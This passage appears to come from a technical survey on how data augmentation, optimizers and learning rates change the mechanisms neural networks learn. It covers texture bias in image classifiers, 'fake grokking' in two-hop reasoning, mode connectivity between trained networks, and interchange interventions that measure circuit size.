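Much of the evidence from real photos concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to people and to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Of the answers that matched one of the two objects, 96% of people's and 22% of the network's matched the shape.

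The researchers then repainted every training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made texture useless as a cue. After training on these images, called Stylized-ImageNet, the same kind of network chose the shape 81% of the time. But its accuracy on ordinary photos was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, produced part of this effect with milder changes. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and added the changes one at a time, applying most of them to a random half of the images. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

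| Change to training | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Answers by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 76.6% | 19.5% |
| Colour distortion | 76.9% | 25.8% |
| Blur | 76.8% | 30.7% |
| Noise | 75.9% | 36.1% |
| Milder cropping | 73.5% | 48.7% |
| More frequent augmentation | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| Longer training | 71.1% | 62.2% |

In the first three rows, accuracy on ordinary photos stays within 0.3 percentage points, while the share of answers based on shape rises by more than half. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rises, from 22.4% to 29.0%. Further changes make the network rely more on shape but reduce accuracy by increasing amounts.

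Developers use random cropping because it improves accuracy, but it also makes networks rely less on shape. Compared with always using the centre of the photo, random cropping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6% and lowered the share of answers based on shape from 28.4% to 19.5%. This is probably because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture.

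Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks' late layers contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. Augmentation may therefore mostly change how much a cue influences the answer, much as the digit and the pixel had different influence under SGD and Muon.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the mixed pictures measure, because the borrowed surface often contains small pieces of shape and covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photo into a six-by-six grid of patches and shuffled them.

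A ResNet-50 network trained with a basic recipe was 95.4% accurate on unaltered photos, and one trained with a modern recipe was 93.1% accurate. Shuffling patches of the photos left the basic network with 28% of its accuracy and the modern one with 62%. Smoothing away texture left them with 80% and 87%, so the basic network depended far more on local shape than on texture.

The gap between the two networks is large, but augmentation is only one possible cause. The modern recipe also used stronger regularization and longer training, and some augmentations resemble the shuffling test closely enough to train the network for it.

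He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, isolated augmentation better. They trained image classifiers with the same architecture and starting weights, varied the type and strength of augmentation, and recorded each network's activations for the same 10,000 unaltered test images. Each image then corresponds to a point in the space of activations. To compare two networks, the researchers centred both clouds of points, scaled them to the same size and rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. The remaining difference is an angle:

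ρ = arccos(max Tr(Z₂ᵀZ₁O))

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the centred and scaled activations, and the maximum is over all rotations and reflections O. If the two clouds have the same arrangement, the angle is zero.

Stronger augmentation moved the activations further along a fairly smooth path. Eight types of augmentation moved them in different directions, roughly 60 to 81 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space this large would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart, so the effects partly overlap.

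The researchers also added patches of noise to the training images. Weak noise changed the activations about as much as a new random start did, and noise with a standard deviation above about 0.2 changed them more. Pairs of augmentations whose directions differed more also gained more accuracy when the researchers averaged their networks' predictions, so the internal differences have some connection to the networks' answers. These measurements describe how activations are arranged but do not identify a circuit.

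### Two-hop questions

To answer "What is the capital of the country where Picasso was born?", a network can combine the facts that Picasso was born in Spain and that Spain's capital is Madrid. Each fact is one hop, and Spain, which connects them, is the bridge entity. Researchers train networks to answer such questions without writing out the intermediate step.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this task to test whether augmentation that speeds up grokking leads to the same mechanism. Its dataset has 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 in all. The network saw all of them as single facts during training, along with 18 two-hop questions for every ordinary fact. The researchers kept 2,000 facts out of these two-hop questions and used them for the test questions.

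In the intended circuit, the network finds "Spain" in its middle layers and then uses it to look up "Madrid". A standard transformer has trouble with the second lookup because each layer has its own weights. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found that when such a network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up a fact from a bridge entity. He et al. avoided this problem with a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so the weights that store a fact are available for both hops.

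To look for the bridge entity, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to activations from a middle layer and shows which word those activations would produce. They recorded whether that word was the correct bridge entity.

Without augmentation, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to recover the bridge entity consistently for the test questions. Its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

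The researchers then added two-hop questions that combine a held-out fact with an ordinary one. If the held-out facts are Picasso's birth country and Spain's capital, one added question could ask for the language of Picasso's birth country, which uses the Picasso fact as the first hop. Another could ask for the capital of Dalí's birth country, which uses the Spain fact as the second hop. The added questions don't include the test question, which combines both held-out facts by asking for the capital of Picasso's birth country.

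With both kinds of added question, the network learned the task within 300,000 steps, and it recovered the correct bridge entity every time it answered a test question correctly. The augmentation therefore shortened training by about 70% and, as far as the logit lens can show, led to the same circuit.

The outcome was different with "second hop full augmentation", which adds only questions like the one about Dalí. Accuracy on the test questions again rose late, so the curve looked like grokking. But the correct answers did not depend on recovering the bridge entity correctly in the middle layers. He and colleagues call such networks "fake grokked".

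The researchers did not work out how these networks reach their answers. The added questions have the same final answers as the test questions, so the networks may have learned a more direct route from a person to a capital.

The logit lens alone cannot settle this, because a network may not use a bridge entity that can be read with the lens, and may use one that can't. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) could read off the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases when their network had only memorized its training questions.

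Replacing activations gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues took the activations for a bridge entity from one fact, inserted them into a different two-hop question with the same bridge entity, and checked whether the answer remained correct. The success rate rose with accuracy on new questions. But He and colleagues did not report this test for the fake-grokked networks.

### Learning new facts

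For a second kind of evidence, He and colleagues continued training the networks on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions answerable from the old facts. They then asked two-hop questions involving the new facts.

The networks with the intended circuit could often use a new fact in the first hop straight away. For example, if the new fact were that Picasso's favourite country is Peru, such a network could name the capital of Picasso's favourite country without training on that question. The network trained with both kinds of augmentation was as good at this as the one that had grokked naturally.

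When the new fact belonged in the second hop, these networks recovered the bridge entity but still failed to answer. They needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Even the intended circuit therefore does not work for every fact the network knows.

The fake-grokked networks did worse. They memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones, although they had performed about as well as the others on the original test questions. This is evidence, independent of the logit lens, that their mechanism was different. He and colleagues present the results as learning curves, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

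The experiment covers only transformers that reuse their layers. The researchers tried only a few kinds of augmentation because runs often took more than a million steps. They do not know in general which added questions lead to fake grokking.

### Standard transformers and real facts

The second hop also matters in standard transformers. When Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second hop of all training questions, their network failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, even though it could use the same facts in the first.

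Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved this problem without adding two-hop questions. They repeated each single fact with a placeholder in front, which moved it to the position of the second hop. Accuracy on held-out two-hop questions rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if ordinary facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still contained two-hop questions about ordinary facts. They suggest that the shared format lets the network apply what it learned from ordinary facts to the held-out ones, but they tested this only by measuring accuracy.

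Another augmentation adds training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Spain is Spain". *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning succeeds with these examples and fails without them. According to Venuto and Venuto, the researchers who introduced the method attribute its success to a direct shortcut from the subject to the answer. The method failed on Venuto and Venuto's own, more complex task when they left out the two-hop training questions.

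Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, used data augmentation to induce grokking on real facts from Wikipedia. Their source had only about one multi-step question for every two facts, and earlier work suggested that grokking needs at least 3.6 questions per fact. They used language models to write more facts and questions, some of them factually wrong. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 and 8,000. For questions that chain facts together, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 and 5,000.

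On comparisons that used held-out facts, accuracy rose from 59% to 96% in the best of three runs. On chained questions with held-out facts, it rose only from 3% to 7%, although the network answered 93% of new questions correctly when training had already used the facts in chains. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) had reported the same difference between comparison and chaining on artificial facts. The difference probably arises because a network can look up both facts in a comparison at once, but the second lookup in a chained question depends on the first.

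Abramov and colleagues attribute the improvement to "generalizing circuits", but they did not check for these circuits and left the logit-lens analysis to future work. A late rise in accuracy is weak evidence for a particular circuit, since accuracy also rose late in the fake-grokked networks. A network could also answer some of the comparisons by recognizing that both place names sound French.

### Were the networks solving the same problem?

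Someone could object that augmentation changes the task itself, so it is not surprising that two networks trained on different examples learn different mechanisms.

This is a good objection to the Stylized-ImageNet result. Texture no longer identified the objects, and Geirhos and colleagues call it a "much harder task". The network was also 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photos. The objection also applies to the lower rows of Hermann and colleagues' table, because accuracy falls as shape-based answers increase.

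Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on both stylized and ordinary photos and then fine-tuned it on ordinary photos alone. It reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly higher than the standard network. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that 22.9% of its answers followed shape, compared with 36.6% before fine-tuning and 22.2% for the standard network. On a newer measure of sensitivity to shape, the fine-tuned network still scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the standard one. Whether the objection holds for this case therefore depends on the measure.

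The objection is weaker against the results for colour distortion and blur. The labels stayed the same, and the networks were equally accurate on ordinary photos but resolved conflicts between shape and texture differently. The comparison by He, Williams and Harvey also avoids part of the objection, because every network processed the same unaltered images. Both cases show that augmentation affects how networks handle the same images, but neither shows that the networks learned different algorithms.

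The two-hop experiment is the best evidence against the objection. The added questions follow from the same facts by the same rule, and the test questions were identical in all three runs. Adding both kinds of question changed the training data more than adding only the second-hop kind, yet the network still recovered the bridge entity. A change in the data is therefore not enough to explain why the fake-grokked networks failed to recover it. However, the three networks received different amounts of information about the held-out facts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from a tendency to learn one mechanism over another.

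## Mode connectivity: are two solutions joined by a path of low loss?

The tests so far required knowing something specific about the task, such as that a two-hop question has a bridge entity or that texture can compete with shape. Researchers can also compare any two networks of the same architecture without such knowledge, by measuring the loss of the networks that lie between them in weight space.

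### Straight lines and barriers

The digit classifier with 13,002 weights and biases corresponds to a point in a space with 13,002 dimensions. Every point in that space is a network, and every network has a loss. A mode is a low-loss point where training has ended. To move from network A to network B in a straight line, a program mixes their weights in changing proportions:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

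Here θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights, and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The loss barrier is the highest rise above a steady change from one end to the other:

barrier = max over λ of [L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)]

If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.6. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero.

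The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a large loss barrier, but a curved path often avoids it. *Model Merging* (2026) credits this discovery to two independent groups, led by Garipov and Draxler. Garipov's group found that two straight segments joined at a well-chosen bend were enough. Draxler's group found paths along which both training and test loss stayed almost constant.

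### Barriers that come from symmetry

Two networks can compute the same function even when a loss barrier separates them. One example is a network with two weights, u and v, that outputs uvx for an input x. The target is x, so the squared error is (uv − 1)²x². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give exactly x. Their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input, so the factor (uv − 1)² rises from 0 at either solution to 1 at the midpoint. This barrier exists only because flipping the signs of both weights leaves uv unchanged.

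A curved path does not help here, because u has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and the output is zero when it does. With a second pair of weights, the output becomes (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, and a path can connect the two solutions without changing it. The path starts with the first pair at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). First, u₂ rises to 1, which changes nothing while v₂ is zero. Then v₁ falls to 0 as v₂ rises to 1, so the sum stays at 1. Now u₁ can move to −1 without affecting the output. Finally, v₁ falls to −1 as v₂ falls back to 0, which again keeps the sum at 1, and u₂ returns to 0. Spare capacity therefore makes it easier to connect solutions.

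Symmetry can also create a path of constant loss. The weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, and so does every point on the curve uv = 1 between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses symmetries of the loss to explain why many solutions are connected.

In ordinary networks, the main concern is the order of the neurons. For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as the sum of their outputs. One neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and is active for positive inputs, and the other has a weight of −1 and is active for negative inputs. A second network might have the same neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of zero, so the output is always zero.

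Researchers therefore reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier. Weight matching looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Even a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders, so these methods search for a good match without checking every order.

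Matching works best in very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ainsworth and colleagues had to widen ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to 32 times its normal width to lower the barrier sufficiently. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that at normal and double width, the barriers stay large even after matching.

Transformers have further symmetries. For example, one can rotate the activations that pass from layer to layer and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for several such symmetries and found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

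Networks that share part of their training often need no matching. According to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), two runs can end up linearly connected if they share roughly the first 10% of training and then see the examples in different orders. The same often holds for models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) found low-loss straight lines between versions of CLIP, a model that pairs images with text, even though each version was fine-tuned on a different handful of examples.

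### Networks that rely on a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether low-loss paths also join networks that rely on different features. To get such networks, they added easy cues to the class to three sets of small images. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they added a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together identified one of 100 classes. In the third dataset, they attached a picture of a piece of clothing to each CIFAR-10 image, using a different type for each class.

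Networks learn such simple cues before they learn to recognize the objects. The researchers could therefore make one network rely on the cue by including it in the training data, and make another rely on the object by leaving the cue out. They used two types of convolutional network, VGG-13 and ResNet-18.

Their definition of a mechanism starts from the idea that a set of independent variables, such as the object's shape and the position of the box, determines each image. An intervention changes one variable and leaves the others alone. A network f is invariant to an intervention on variable i if its average loss stays the same:

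L(f on the original data) = average over α of L(f on the data with variable i set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. A cow classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the grass are dissimilar, because moving the cow to a beach affects only the second. The definition depends on how networks respond to altered inputs, so it is coarser than comparing their intermediate quantities. The Clock and the Pizza would count as similar, since both give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

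Lubana and colleagues first joined a cue network to an object network with a curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

The end points θ₁ and θ₂ are fixed, and training adjusts θ₁₂ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. Such curves were easy to find, but straight lines between the same networks crossed a loss barrier, even after activation matching.

The curves were flat only on the kind of data used to find them. When the researchers moved the boxes to random positions, accuracy varied along the curve, so the networks on it differed in how much they relied on the cue. This fits a theorem they draw on, which guarantees a continuous low-loss path between any two solutions, whichever features they use, if the network has enough neurons.

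The researchers also took networks trained with the cue and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still followed the cue when it reappeared. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two networks, and the new one ignored the cue. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if the cue had been present in every original training image, because those networks had learned nothing about the objects and had to learn a new mechanism.

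Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar.

Their proof mainly supports the converse, for a simplified network that adds up the outputs of one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Suppose the network fits every example perfectly all along a straight line between two solutions, so its output for each example stays constant. Along the line, each neuron's output either changes at a constant rate or bends upwards where the neuron switches on or off. Upward bends cannot cancel each other, so no neuron can switch. The networks at the two ends must therefore use the same neurons for the same examples. The researchers then argue that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot match like this, however their neurons are ordered. This shows that different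 mechanisms can cause a barrier but does not rule out other causes.

### Using a barrier to change the mechanism

Lubana and colleagues turned the conjecture into a training method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It needs the original data with the cue and a small set of clean images without it, and it minimizes a loss with three terms:

- The ordinary classification loss on the clean images.
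- The average of |1 − L(θ(t))|, where L(θ(t)) is the loss on cue images at a random point on the line back to the original network. Making this term small creates a barrier with a loss of about 1.
- The squared distance between the network's average activations for cue images and for clean images of the same class, averaged over the classes.

The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, when 60% of the original training images contained the cue. Fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images. The last column uses images with the object replaced but the box kept, so a high score means the network relies on the box. A network that ignores the box would score about 10%.

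| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Connectivity-based, without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

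Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy of the complete methods on clean images but left the network dependent on the box. Connectivity-based fine-tuning removed almost all of this dependence, but its accuracy on clean images was 1.6 percentage points lower. Training a new network on the 2,500 clean images alone reached only 47.5% accuracy.

The last row shows that on CIFAR-10, matching the average activations produced much of the improvement even without the barrier. The barrier mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a randomly placed box was 17.5% without it and 36.4% with the full method. The full method was also less successful on CIFAR-100 when the cue had been more common. With the cue in 90% of the original images, the network still followed the box in 46% of the images with a replaced object.

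A barrier also doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. One test on the images with attached clothing used the method without matching the average activations. When 80% of the original images had contained the clothing cue, the resulting network classified 71.3% of clean images correctly but only 20.1% of images with the correct clothing, because it had learned to avoid the class that the clothing indicated.

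The method requires a developer to know which cue to remove and to have images without it, so it is more useful as evidence about the geometry of the loss than as a general remedy for shortcuts.

### Text classifiers with the same score

The cues in those experiments were artificial, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar split without adding any. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT with the same recipe to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer.

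"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but it does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that checks only for shared words would accept both inferences. The researchers tested for this shortcut with pairs of sentences that share their words, but where the second does not follow from the first.

To compare the models, they used a stricter version of the barrier called the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the straight line. Suppose the loss at five points along the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. There is no barrier between the ends, because the loss never rises above 0.5. But between the two points where the loss is 0.3, it rises to 0.45, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

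The models fell into two groups, with small gaps inside each group and larger gaps between them. The smaller group had 12 models. Average accuracy on ordinary test sentences was 84.4% in the larger group and 83.9% in the smaller one. On the misleading pairs, it was 30.1% in the larger group and 9.6% in the smaller one, both below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers conclude that the smaller group mostly compares words, while the larger group takes some account of sentence structure.

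Differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the gaps, because a method for matching neurons between models left the neurons in their original order. More training did not merge the groups. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the boundary between groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but models near the centre of a group moved even closer to it.

The link between groups and strategies was weaker on that task. On a 0-to-1 scale, the two groups averaged 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary questions and 0.436 and 0.424 on specially reworded ones, so the reworded questions hardly separated the groups better than the ordinary ones did. On a third task, judging grammar, one of the 48 models stood apart, and it handled unfamiliar sentences better than the rest.

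The groups also depended on how the models were trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups. The groups in BERT largely disappeared when the researchers trained the last layer first and then the whole model.

### Does a barrier show different mechanisms?

A barrier alone does not show that two networks learned different algorithms, as the example of the network with two weights illustrates. Matching removes some of the barriers that symmetry causes, but the search may miss the best match or leave out a relevant symmetry. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because someone can always attribute a barrier between similar networks to a symmetry that nobody has found.

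The barriers between fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa were about as large as those between copies of BERT, but the RoBERTa copies did not divide into groups with different strategies. Large barriers are therefore not enough to show that models use different strategies. In BERT, the plain distance between two models' weights also separated the groups well, so the barrier may add little to this much simpler measurement.

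A barrier is more informative when two networks share a starting point, because symmetry is then a less likely explanation. The networks in the fine-tuning experiments by Lubana and colleagues shared one, and moving the cue confirmed that they used different mechanisms. Without such a test, a barrier is a reason to look for different mechanisms.

### Does a flat path show the same mechanism?

A curved path of low loss can join two networks even when they solve the task differently. Lubana and colleagues found such paths between cue networks and object networks. Juneja and colleagues found similar paths between models from their two groups. Along these, the loss stayed nearly constant on ordinary sentences but rose to a peak on the misleading pairs.

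In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of transformers to add modulo 97 from different random starts and joined them with curved paths. In ten trials, loss along the paths stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% on all possible pairs of numbers. They did not compare the networks' frequencies, but the five networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed each used a different set. A path between two such networks would have to replace one set with the other while keeping accuracy nearly perfect. Training can make a similar change. Sager and colleagues' networks spread their computation over more neurons after grokking while accuracy stayed high.

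A straight path with flat loss is stronger evidence than a curved one, because a program can adjust a curve's bend to keep the loss low. But it does not prove that the two models use the same algorithm. Suppose a model multiplies two thermometer readings by weights and adds the results. The weights (2, 0) use only the first thermometer, and (0, 2) use only the second. As long as the thermometers agree, these two models and every model on the straight line between them give the same output, so the loss is flat even though the two models depend on different thermometers.

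Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mostly theoretical. They argue that if two features are equally simple, a network will usually learn to use both, so networks that rely on only one will be rare.

Ito and colleagues give more reason for caution. They averaged independently trained networks without first matching their neurons, and found that width alone was often enough for the average to work well. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the average was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. Putting the neurons in a random order before averaging did little harm.

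Their explanation is that each network uses only a few of the many directions available in a wide layer, and two networks mostly use different ones. The averaged network then runs both computations side by side. At layer ℓ, its activations are approximately

(1 − λ)^ℓ · (activations of A) + λ^ℓ · (activations of B)

For λ = 0.5 and three layers, the output is one eighth of the sum of the two networks' outputs. Shrinking all the scores equally does not change which class scores highest, so the averaged network predicts the class with the highest summed score. It does change the loss, and Ito and colleagues had to rescale the outputs to bring the barrier close to zero. Their result does not contradict the proof about one-layer networks, because that proof requires the output itself to stay constant, and here the output shrinks.

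Both networks in each pair learned from the same data, so they may well have relied on similar features. But the explanation would also apply to networks that rely on different features. Averaging a very wide cue network with a very wide object network would test this directly.

Kiss and colleagues also found that matched networks are not simply copies of each other. In ResNet-20 networks 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way towards a matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards a random point at the same distance did not help, so the small gain evidently came from something useful in the partner.

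### AdamW and Muon in the same landscape

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, tested whether the optimizer affects which solutions are connected. The question arises because AdamW and Muon have different implicit biases. With weight decay of strength λ, AdamW converges to solutions in which no weight exceeds 1/λ, while Muon converges to solutions in which no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1/λ.

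In a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, all the perfect solutions within AdamW's limit are provably connected, and so are all those within Muon's. Whether the two sets overlap depends on the data and the strength of weight decay.

In a network with only two hidden neurons, AdamW and Muon can reach solutions that no path of low loss connects. On a dataset constructed so that each neuron has to handle different examples, the perfect solutions form separate regions, one for each way of dividing the examples between the neurons. With suitable weight decay, AdamW's solutions lie in one region and Muon's in another, so the optimizer provably determines which neuron handles which example. Every path between these two regions reaches a loss of at least ½.

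Zhang and colleagues got a different result with larger networks, small GPT-2 models trained on five collections of text. They matched each pair of models before joining them. Straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the line reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

A bent path also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. Along it, the stable rank of one weight matrix, which measures how evenly the matrix's strength is spread over different directions, rose from 60.6 at the AdamW end to 139.9 at the Muon end. The loss went from 3.51 to 3.48 and never exceeded 3.55 at the reported points. The barrier was about 0.06, no higher than the largest barrier between models that shared an optimizer. The barrier height therefore did not reflect the difference between the optimizers that was obvious in the weights. The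 researchers did not examine the models' circuits, so it is unknown whether the models also processed text differently.

Models partway along such paths often did slightly better on unfamiliar text than expected from the models at the two ends. This is relevant to model merging, in which developers average the weights of several models to combine their abilities. Most merging starts from models derived from the same earlier model, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these are much better connected than models trained from scratch.

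### What connectivity adds to the argument

The planted cues are good evidence for the first step of the argument, that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A cue network and an object network can both do well on images with the cue, and a continuous path of low-loss networks can connect them. Low loss on the training data therefore does not determine which of the two mechanisms a network learns. The BERT models show that a realistic task can also allow more than one strategy, although their variation came from chance within a single training recipe.

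The main evidence for the second step, that the recipe influences which mechanism a network learns, comes from varying the learning rate. When Lubana and colleagues trained the same cue network on the same clean images, the learning rate determined whether the network kept using the cue. The proof about AdamW and Muon also supports this step, but only for a network with two hidden neurons.

Whether two solutions are connected doesn't show how quickly training reaches them, because the loss at each point in the space of weights is the same however training got there. Tian and colleagues make this distinction explicit in their account of grokking. The architecture and the data determine which weights give low loss on the training pairs, which give low loss on the held-out pairs, and which, if any, give low loss on both. The learning rate and weight decay affect whether and when training reaches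 weights that give low loss on both.

With an ordinary random split between training and held-out pairs, a network is often trained on 3 + 5 and tested on 5 + 3. Always putting a + b and b + a on the same side of the split changed the geometry without changing the optimizer. The number of training pairs stayed practically the same, but the networks didn't generalize in any of ten runs.

A low-loss path found after training is also not the route that training took, and its length does not indicate how many steps a faster recipe would save. Even the learning-rate result is not a clear case of a speed intervention changing the mechanism, because Lubana and colleagues did not measure how soon each network reached a target score. Developers often raise the learning rate to train faster, but the paper warns that a large one can destroy useful features from pretraining, which makes fine-tuning almost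 as demanding as training from scratch.

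## Why accuracy does not show the change, and what experiments can show

Neither low loss along a path nor a high test score shows how the networks compute their answers. The fourth step of the argument, that the usual scores do not show a change of mechanism, is a case of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The random start or the training recipe then determines which model results, and the models may act differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues described the problem in 2022, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces some of the ambiguity in interpretability to it.

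### Which tests can show a difference

A test can distinguish two rules only if it contains inputs on which they disagree, so adding more photos of cows on grass cannot distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the grass. If one in a hundred cow photos in an ordinary test set has no grass, the rules disagree on those photos, but this changes the average score by at most one percentage point.

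Inputs from outside the source, such as the beach photo or images in which the digit and the pixel indicate different labels, can immediately distinguish the rules. But someone has to suspect that the network uses the grass or the pixel before they can choose such inputs.

For some pairs of networks, no input reveals a difference in output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example using two networks of four unreliable on-off units. In one network, each unit receives signals from the other three, while in the other, the units pass a signal along a chain. After two updates, both networks give the same output with the same probability for every input, so only setting the input and reading this output can never distinguish them. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording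 all four units gives the same odds after about four.

Sometimes recording is not enough either, and the experimenter has to alter the network. In a related network of five units, two are hidden. A unit's reliability ranges from 0, if it ignores its inputs, to 1, if it is perfect. The recordings depend only on the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5 (both products are 0.32). Setting one of the hidden units directly can distinguish the two cases.

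### How many components carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues then compared trained networks by asking how few components carry the answer. Their method, an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a donor. The experimenter copies the activations of a set of components S from the donor run into the base run and checks whether the network now gives the answer that is right for the donor. The success rate μ(S) is the share of cases in which it does. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

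M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }

The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a state forward in six hidden units. The networks read six-bit sequences and reported after each bit whether the number of ones so far was odd. Suppose the base sequence starts with 110, the donor sequence starts with 100, and both continue with 010. The base has three ones, which is odd, and the donor has two, which is even. If copying the values of two hidden units from the donor to the base after the third bit changes the final answer from odd to even, those two units carried the information about whether the count was odd in this case.

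All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of them needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. There are only 64 possible six-bit sequences, so no further accuracy test could have revealed the difference.

The language models in the study had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, so the right answer is "Mary". The donor sentence repeats Mary's name instead, which makes "John" the right answer. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The researchers swapped the heads' outputs at the last word. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, trained identically to one another except for their random seeds. For each model, they measured the success rate of each of the 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads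 on 2,048 pairs of sentences.

All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two. The best pair in GPT-2 small succeeded in 46.6% of cases, compared with 90.5% to 97.5% for the best pairs in the others. This gap is far larger than the spread between random seeds, so the recipe may have caused it. But only one model represents OpenAI's recipe, and the other five also calculate attention slightly differently.

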